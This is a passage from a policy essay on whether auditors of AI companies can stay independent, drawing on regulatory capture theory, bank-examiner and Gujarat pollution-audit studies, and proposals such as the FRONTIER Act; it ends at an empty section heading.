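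Meta paid for the study. The academics took none of its money and had the final say over the research design and the interpretation of the results. But Meta gives raw data on individual users only to researchers it employs, so the academics gave up access to that data by refusing to become employees. They could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have worked with network data after all. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He could not tell whether this incident was an example of that or a misunderstanding.

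Meta's researchers also recommended finishing first the papers they expected to show the smallest effects. They may have done so only because those papers were quicker to analyse, but the early headlines were favourable to Facebook.

The hope of being given access again can influence an auditor even when nobody interferes with her current work. Brundage and colleagues accept that banning payment by results does not solve this, because she may still think the next invitation depends on a favourable finding. A legal right of entry would help much more. But it would not make staff volunteer what they know, which is one reason to give whistleblowers a protected channel.

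### Experts who come from the industry

The people best able to examine an AI company have often worked for one, and many own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any they hold. If a long cooling-off period for former employees proves too restrictive, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the lead auditor understands enough to overrule the subcontractor.

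Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and then founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its donors include employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage describes as people who want more accountability. His experience is a reason to take the assurance levels seriously, but several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business if companies adopted the scheme.

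In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the industry through donors, board members and former staff. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, and finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator waiting to hear about a job at the company could pass it. These gaps make bias possible but don't show that any particular evaluation was biased. They would also be easy to close, because asking about job offers doesn't shrink the pool of experts.

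### What to leave out of a public report

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. But full publication can do harm, and the UK AI Security Institute, summarising the proposal, notes an exception for details that could help an attacker, such as test data on biological weapons or methods for getting round a model's safeguards.

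Such exceptions are open to abuse, because a company can describe an embarrassing fact as a dangerous one. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a Financial Express column, suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide on redactions. The company could correct errors and supply further evidence, but the published version would include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. The reviewer would also have to pass the independence test.

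Claims about public benefit should need fewer redactions than claims about weapons. The secrets in a compute allocation record are mostly commercial, and totals published a few months late would reveal little. Interviews are a harder case. O'Neill warns that people who expect everything they say to become public may "massage the truth", so validators who publish transcripts could get blander answers. They will probably learn more by keeping the interviews confidential and publishing their conclusions.

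### Answerable to whom?

Yoshino and Lemos want an oversight body to control its own membership, which protects it from the company. That control could also leave the public unable to replace members who have become lazy or partial. By contrast, Ostrom's monitors answer to the users, although a later version, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, makes them only "at least partially" accountable.

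A validator that answers to users can also fail the public. Farmers along one stretch of river can agree to take too much water and leave the farms downstream dry. Similarly, a popular company's customers might dismiss a validator who found that their cheap service harmed other people. A formal duty to the public doesn't guarantee much either. In 2002 O'Neill observed that British schools and hospitals were supposedly accountable to the public but really answered to regulators, government departments and funders. She thinks there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

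Much of the conflict eases if those who control the validator's office don't control its findings. A legislature or a panel of citizens could choose the validator, set the standard and dismiss her for dishonesty or incompetence, but could not change a finding or cut her budget during her term. The fixed, staggered terms that Yoshino and Lemos recommend would suit this arrangement, as long as someone other than the sitting members chose their successors. But the public may have to put up with a mediocre validator until her term ends.

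## How do watchdogs come to serve the few they watch?

A fixed term protects a validator from dismissal, but she may still want a job afterwards at the company she oversees, or come to see its problems as its managers do. Such capture can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision.

### Why the company cares more than the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member of a large group gains little from contributing and can leave the work to others. In 1971 the economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation and concluded that industries often get the rules they want. Suppose a lenient ruling is worth $500 million to a company and costs 100 million people $10 each. The public loses twice what the company gains, but the company can sensibly spend tens of millions on lawyers and lobbyists,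 while hardly anybody will spend an afternoon reading a ruling to save $10.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that warns against hasty AI rules, names three features that make a sector prone to regulatory capture, all of which AI has: rapid innovation, a large gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and highly concentrated resources.

Groups besides AI companies also have large stakes in AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, any of whom might try to sway a central AI regulator. For example, a medical association could press a validator to reject a cheap diagnostic system that would have served patients well.

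### Information, jobs, friends and budgets

A company can influence a validator simply by knowing more than she does. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask experts for help, and in AI many of the experts work for the companies being checked. These experts can answer every question truthfully and still influence which questions the officials think are worth asking.

Legal scholars use "information capture" for a cruder tactic, in which well-funded participants submit more technical material than officials can assess. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business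 comments of equal length. So companies were evidently not overwhelming officials with references under their own names. But trade associations, which typically represent the same industries, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study also measured citations rather than influence, and its data did not cover private meetings.

Academics could supply independent expertise, but many have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. That count includes both old research awards and recent salaries, so it shows that ties are common but doesn't measure how strong they are.

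The revolving door, the movement of staff between companies and the bodies that oversee them, offers a more direct reward. An examiner who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, or may be tougher on it because a talent for finding problems makes her worth hiring. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and two of the experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He then co-founded Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

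Watchdogs can come to share the outlook of the people they watch without being rewarded for it. People who trained in the same laboratories and go to the same conferences tend to find the same arguments convincing. One interviewee recalled asking a group of academics at a conference on AI ethics, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and a large share had. Another thought that some elected officials echo technology executives because they enjoy being near them. No rule can ban an examiner from having friends, and many of the experts saw no targeted remedy for this kind of influence.

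Control over a watchdog's budget and appointments influences it less directly. American banks can choose their supervisor by choosing between a state and a national charter. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) recount in *Inconsistent Regulators* that the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after its previous supervisors had scrutinised its property appraisals more closely and criticised one of its riskier types of loan. A supervisor that loses a bank can also lose that bank's fees, much as an auditor loses a client. In AI, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described government posts that stay empty unless an outside party funds them, which gives companies an opportunity to do so.

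### What honesty has to be worth

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models capture as a trade. In simplified form, a legislature hires an examiner to look into a company. She sometimes finds evidence that would cost the company money, and she can either report it or say that she found nothing. Let S be what hiding the evidence is worth to the company, which is also the most it would spend to win her over. Much of that money would be lost, because the company can't simply pay her in cash. It might instead promise her a consulting job in three years, which costs the company more than it is worth to her today and may attract an investigation. Let k be the value that reaches her for each dollar the company spends. The company can then offer her at most kS, so she will report the evidence only if honesty is worth more than kS to her.

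If S is $1 billion and k is 0.1, honesty must be worth more than $100 million to an examiner. No public body pays an examiner close to that much, and it would have to offer the same to every employee who could suppress the evidence alone. The sum also grows with the company's size. If a finding were worth 1% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, S would be about $2.2 billion and kS about $220 million. An examiner who stood to earn that much from an adverse finding would also have a strong reason to invent one.

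Professional pride and the fear of prison, as well as pay, make honesty worth something to an examiner. A government can also reduce both k and S. Bans on gifts and long waiting periods before an examiner may join the company reduce k. If they cut it to 0.01, honesty needs to be worth only $10 million to the examiner. S, the value to the company of hiding the evidence, falls if the company expects the truth to come out anyway. With a 90% chance that a whistleblower or a second examiner will expose the same evidence, S drops to about $100 million and the required value of honesty drops to $1 million. A good salary, a pension and a reputation could plausibly add up to that.

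Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best organisational response to capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. That partly conflicts with the test of consequence, which requires that a failed audit cost the company something. A single annual verdict on whether a company keeps its licence makes S very large. Fifty smaller findings a year, worth $20 million each and made by different examiners, could add up to the same penalty, but at a k of 0.1 each examiner's honesty would need to be worth only $2 million.

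The model is less useful when the examiner and the company aren't trading anything. Higher pay would not change what an examiner reports if they share the company's outlook and sincerely see no problem, or if they never received the relevant logs and so have nothing to conceal.

### Two examiners for the same bank

Leniency is hard to measure because companies often choose who examines them, and a weak company may choose a gentle examiner. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying American banks whose examiners were assigned in rotation. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule, not the bank's condition, determines whose turn it is. Both supervisors apply the same rulebook and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), so the study could compare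 the ratings the two gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all rating downgrades, and 73% of those for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. State examiners made more of the upgrades, which undid some of the federal downgrades. On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the normal variation in that bank's ratings. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

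The more lenient examiners seem to have missed real trouble, though a tougher examiner isn't always right. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, and a wide gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted later distress. The true difference in toughness may be larger than the study found, because some banks tidied up their books before a federal visit. The rotation between state and federal examiners covers only fairly healthy and mostly small banks, so the results may not apply to very large ones.

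The reasons for the leniency are less clear. In the abstract of their 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences. In the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the revolving door. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about the local economy. They were also short of money and trained staff. An official who is lenient with a bank to protect local jobs may be making a mistake, but it is not obvious that the bank has captured her.

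### How to prove it

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift. A rule that suits the industry is not enough to prove capture, since some rules suit both the industry and the public.

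The bank study meets part of this standard. It reasonably defines the public interest as supervisors catching failing banks early, and it shows that some supervisors didn't serve that interest. It doesn't show that the banks were the cause.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against accusing agencies of capture too loosely. Capture comes in degrees, and an agency that sometimes favors an industry may still do more good than no agency. People who treat every agency as captured tend to conclude that abolition is the only remedy, which may be what the industry wants. A forum post, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses its title to name the tactic of alleging capture to block regulation. Wei and colleagues likewise question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests.

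### Lobbying over AI

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academia in 10 and the selective release of information in 9.

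Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and in what terms. Some companies, for example, told policymakers that regulation would cost the United States its race with China. Others preferred to argue about engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics.

Most of the interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, although Stigler's theory had led many people to expect that large firms would seek strict rules to keep out small ones. Most did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviewees also named 14 goals for regulation, which makes the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test difficult. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took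 place when the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a darker view and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers analysed news articles published around large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence policy but weaker evidence that they succeed, because reporters rarely know what an official would have decided without that influence.

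### A company proposes its own overseer

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a US federal law that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The law would also override state laws on the same risks, such as those in California and New York.

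Khan (2026) critiques the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that an evaluation that can't stop a release is not really a gate, and that the deadline makes it weakest when CAISI is busiest. A company could avoid scrutiny under this scheme by keeping CAISI's budget small, without winning over any examiners. Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for the whole agency, the same amount needed in the model above to keep one examiner honest about one billion-dollar finding.

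Khan expects the companies' most lasting influence to come from measurement. The blueprint asks CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI, and to use figures the developers supply. Whoever defines the measure has a large say in what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the industry's knowledge, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and decide the final wording itself. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies, since few others have the skills, but the blueprint has no rules on conflicts of interest or waiting periods.

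She also worries about timing. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but the new evaluation methods will take years to develop, and in the meantime there might be no working rules at either the state or federal level.

OpenAI has reasonable arguments for parts of this. It wants several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper", and there is less reason to capture a body that cannot block a release. Developers would also remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks publication and liability would be enough for most of the framework, but not for catastrophes, which no lawsuit can undo. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. She also asks why the United States needs a new industry of private assessors when about five companies develop the most advanced models and government staff could assess them directly.

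The blueprint shows publicly what OpenAI wants, so people like Khan can criticise it, but it does not show that OpenAI has captured anyone. OpenAI's competitors don't all want the same thing. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic published a framework under which, in Khan's account, the government could block or reverse releases that fail its tests. Even if Congress adopted OpenAI's version nearly unchanged, a critic alleging capture would still have to show that it served the public worse than the alternatives and that OpenAI's efforts were the reason. CAISI's evaluations, like other safety audits, would not cover who gets the gains from AI.

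### More than one watchdog

If one watchdog can fail, one remedy is to have several. Laffont and another economist, David Martimort, modelled this in 1999. In their model, a single regulator who knows everything about a company can offer to hide all of it for a payment. If two regulators each see only part of the evidence, each can hide only that part, and neither knows what the other will report. Dividing the work therefore makes each regulator's silence worth less to the company.

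The benefit of having several watchdogs depends heavily on whether they fail for separate reasons. If three watchdogs each have a 30% chance of being captured, and those chances are independent, the chance that all three are captured is only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a common cause, such as a shared funder, captures all three bodies at once. When that doesn't happen, each body still has a 12.5% chance of being captured independently. Studying one body alone would reveal no difference, because its overall chance of capture is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But the chance that all three are captured is now about 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), over seven times what it was before. Adding a fourth body of the same kind would leave that figure at about 20%, while halving the chance of the common cause would cut it to about 10%.

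Many things could cause AI watchdogs to fail together. Several evaluators may depend on the same donors, hire from the same few laboratories and see only what the same company lets them see. OpenAI's blueprint would have many private assessors, but all would use CAISI's methods to check measurements that developers supply. An error in those methods, or a bias the industry had introduced, would affect every assessor. The blueprint would also remove state regulators from this field, even though they answer to different voters and legislatures.

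The 2.7% figure assumes that one honest body can raise the alarm alone. If all three had to agree before anyone could act, a single captured body could block them, and the chance that at least one is captured is about 66%. Letting each body publish independently avoids this but produces more false alarms. If each wrongly accuses an honest company 10% of the time, the company will face at least one false accusation in about 27% of cases.

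Outsiders can serve as an extra watchdog at little cost. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole (1988) consider a regulator who identifies with the industry but must hold a public hearing before making a rule. Advocacy groups can use the hearing to try to change the proposal. How much this helps depends on how well the groups can monitor the regulator, and in AI that would require access to much of the same evidence.

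Splitting oversight has drawbacks beyond the extra salaries. Companies may play one body off against another or move to the most lenient, as Countrywide did. Each body may also wait for the other to act. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, had two federal supervisors when it collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history. A congressional investigation put much of the blame on delays caused by the two supervisors' inconsistent oversight.

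Before the rotation in the banking study began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw each bank in every period. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in the same year, so the supervisors began to take turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient as a result, because the tougher examiner was absent half the time. A government that wants the protection of two watchdogs will probably have to pay for both to examine the company in the same year.

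## Can an auditor paid by the company be trusted?

The bank examiners in the rotation study worked for governments, but a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor and decides whether to hire her again. An auditor who writes an unwelcome report may therefore lose the client. Outsiders can seldom tell how much this distorts her findings, because they don't know what an honest audit would have found. Researchers could tell in an experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, because they sent a second team to measure the same things.

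### 473 factories

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three different seasons, for about a day each time, measures pollutants in the factory's water and smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, though the rules included some safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a false report could cost a firm its certificate. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

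The regulator let Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues change this system for some of the 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A lottery put 233 factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, then re-measured a random fifth of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that re-checks could happen but not where. In the second year their pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per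 audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% of the factories over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

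The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them by lottery, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Some auditors probably still cheated, since 39% of the particle readings auditors reported under the new rules fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

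About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator usually reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from accurate audits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit.

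### Which part did the work?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the re-checks, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. Two comparisons hint that pay for accuracy and the re-checks helped. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and audit firms that had recently been re-checked became more accurate even at factories under the old rules. But neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

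Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the package to depend on one another. With re-checks but no random assignment, factories could still shop around, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. With random assignment at the old price, the fee would not cover the measurements. Without re-checks, auditors could return a higher fee to the factory as a kickback. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't cite Gujarat as proof that this part works alone.

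### Protecting a $2 million fee

Suppose an auditor will lose a client's $2 million fee if she reports what she found, and has a 5% chance of being caught if she hides it. Hiding it then costs her 5% of the penalty on average, so if she cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $40 million ($2 million ÷ 0.05) before she does better by reporting. If the client would otherwise have paid that fee every year for ten years, the required penalty is nearer $400 million.

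Actual fines can be far smaller. The policy analyst Keller Scholl reports in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000. That is less than a $2 million fee even if detection is certain, and with a 5% chance of detection the expected fine is only $37,250. An auditor who is caught can also face lawsuits and lose other clients, but those losses would have to make up nearly all of the $40 million needed to outweigh the fee at a 5% chance of detection.

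Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the penalty. If a re-check always exposes a false report, re-checking one report in five, as Gujarat did, lowers the required penalty to $10 million. Random assignment instead reduces what the auditor gains from a false report, because a client that can't dismiss her can't threaten her fee. The client could still offer her a bribe or a future job, as in the general model of capture, but that would be an active and probably illegal step, whereas under the usual system it only has to hire someone else next year.

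### Andersen and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's clients left after the scandal, and by the end of 2002 it had stopped auditing listed companies.

A firm can hardly suffer a larger penalty than collapse, yet the prospect of it didn't keep Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron honest. One likely reason is that the partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that single client, while the damage to reputation would fall on the whole firm. The threat may also be less credible now. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few would be left.

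The credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate them. In Scholl's account, if an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. The US government had certified the agencies, but punishment came years later and never threatened their survival, whereas an agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business at once.

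Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the view that payment was part of the problem. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's monitoring team, which reviewed ratings afterwards, judged complex loan packages more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study had a lottery like Gujarat's, but both results are what one would expect if agencies were protecting their fees.

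### What the 2002 reform changed

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Until then, accountants had largely reviewed one another. The new board decides who may audit companies listed in the United States, inspects the auditors' work, investigates failures and imposes fines. The act also required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor, and it restricted the consulting work that auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

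These changes make detection more likely and reduce how much money depends on the client's goodwill, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. The board's reach is also limited. FTX fell outside it because it was not a listed company, and financial audits do not test whether a company's technology benefits the public.

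### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

Gujarat's approach depended on a second team being able to measure the same thing with the same equipment. That is possible for some claims about AI companies. If a company says it gave hospitals 10 million chip-hours, a second auditor could recount a sample of the records and ask the hospitals what they received. It is much harder to re-check whether a model is acceptably safe, or whether a medical programme benefited most of the people it affected, because two competent auditors might disagree in good faith. Nobody would know which auditor was more accurate, so tying their pay to accuracy would be close to meaningless.

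With so few leading AI developers, a lenient auditor could go unnoticed for a long time. Auditors in the Gujarat study filed more than 13,000 readings, enough for a pattern of leniency to stand out, but five or so developers receiving two reports each a year would yield only about ten reports. A government would get more evidence by re-checking a fifth of the individual findings at every company than by re-checking one company in five. An auditor would also need months to learn how a large developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such cases.

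They add that a concentrated audit market can encourage honesty even when clients choose their auditors, because reputation matters more there, though American experience suggests that this isn't enough without a regulator. Their argument concerns a market with few auditors, but AI also has few clients. An auditor with two of the five big developers as clients might lose half her income if one left. Assigning auditors by lottery would remove that threat, but with perhaps three audit firms and five developers, auditors and developers would still expect to be paired again.

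The factories also had a regulator that was willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once. More accurate reports on AI companies might change nothing without similar consequences.

### Licensed private verifiers

Most current proposals for auditing AI companies let the company choose its auditor but try to control who can be one. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* summarises the idea: the government sets the objectives, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which could penalise them. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence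 of any regulator that failed to meet the objectives.

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a version that uses private bodies called independent verification organisations. As Scholl describes it, the government would set standards for outcomes and license these verifiers to check AI developers against them. A developer could opt in, choose a verifier and, once certified, gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients fell short of the standards. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, Fathom's verifiers would have no meaningful penalty except dropping a client, which would end their income from it, so they would probably use it rarely.

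California's SB 813 proposed a similar bargain. Under the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies based on their own plans for keeping risks acceptable. Developers certified by these bodies would have had a defence in court if their models injured somebody. Each body would have written much of the standard it applied, making it easier for developers to choose a body with a lenient standard. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct, but the audited company would still have chosen and paid them.

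Hadfield argues for a compulsory federal scheme in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Laws in California, New York and Illinois already require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. She calls this progress but says it leaves developers "grading their own homework".

The scheme Hadfield supports first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have had to hire verifiers licensed by the director of CAISI, the government's AI evaluation centre. Hadfield says CAISI would have set the level of acceptable risk together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would have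 reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it.

In July the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license verifiers, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one to assess whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Retaining a verifier normally means hiring and paying it. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists the thresholds for "very large" as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI, so the requirement would apply to only a few companies.

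The summary from Trahan's office lists duties to report incidents and a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, about 7% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
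| Gujarat, old rules | Government | Factory | Factory | Auditor risks her certificate; factory risks fines or closure |
| Gujarat, new rules | Government | Lottery | Central fund | The same, plus lower pay for inaccurate auditors in the second year |
| Regulatory markets | Government | Developer | Developer | Private regulator can penalise the developer and can itself lose its licence |
| Fathom's voluntary version | Government | Developer | Developer | Developer loses certification and legal protection; verifier risks its licence |
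| SB 813, 2025 version | Private body drafts, attorney general approves | Developer | Presumably developer | Developer loses its legal defence; private body risks its approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Federal law and officials | Developer | Presumably developer | Verifier risks its licence; developer risks civil penalties |

Audits under the FRONTIER Act, like other safety audits, would not cover who gains from AI. A legislature could use the same auditing system to check claims about public benefit, but it would first have to write a standard for judging those claims.

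### Competition on rigour, or on leniency?

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says it is difficult to write rules for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. In Fathom (2026), a statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, he argues that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" will work better than fixed rules. The bill has a single public standard but prescribes no testing method, so verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Scholl reports that Freedman also hopes independent verifiers would separate factual findings from the political decision about what to compel a company to do.

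Adequate tests don't exist yet. Hadfield prefers a paid market to having the government pay CAISI to do the testing, because she thinks a market would attract the money and talent to invent them. The strongest independent work now comes from a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The need for better tests is probably the best argument for Hadfield's model, since even an honest auditor is not much use without them.

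Scholl expects developers to shop for verifiers that are quick, cheap and undemanding, as banks did with rating agencies. Customers may not stop them, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on people who never bought it. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire rules because a fire would burn her own property. Some AI buyers might even prefer a lightly checked product with more features. Scholl also doubts that verifiers can keep facts out of politics, and notes that vaccines became a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe.

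Supporters reply that a verifier has a reputation to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that no developer wants a verifier that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent, and that a verifier could lose its licence for shoddy work. But careful audits are often slow and expensive, so developers' preferences for speed and low prices favour lenient verifiers. The threat of losing a licence is more persuasive, if the government would carry it out. If there were only three verifiers and every very large developer had to retain one, revoking a licence could leave too few verifiers to do the audits. The loss of Andersen made governments reluctant to lose another accounting firm for a similar reason.

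Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for auditors, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is meant to drive innovation. Gujarat's experience suggests that some competition can survive, because auditors there couldn't choose their clients but in the second year competed for a bonus by being accurate. A government could likewise assign verifiers to developers, pay them from a levy on the industry and give more work to those whose findings hold up when re-checked. CAISI would need enough skill to repeat a sample of the audits, but it wouldn't have to carry out all of them. For questions that nobody can yet re-check, the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, and Scholl's worry about the incentive to innovate would be more serious.

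### The bill in December 2026

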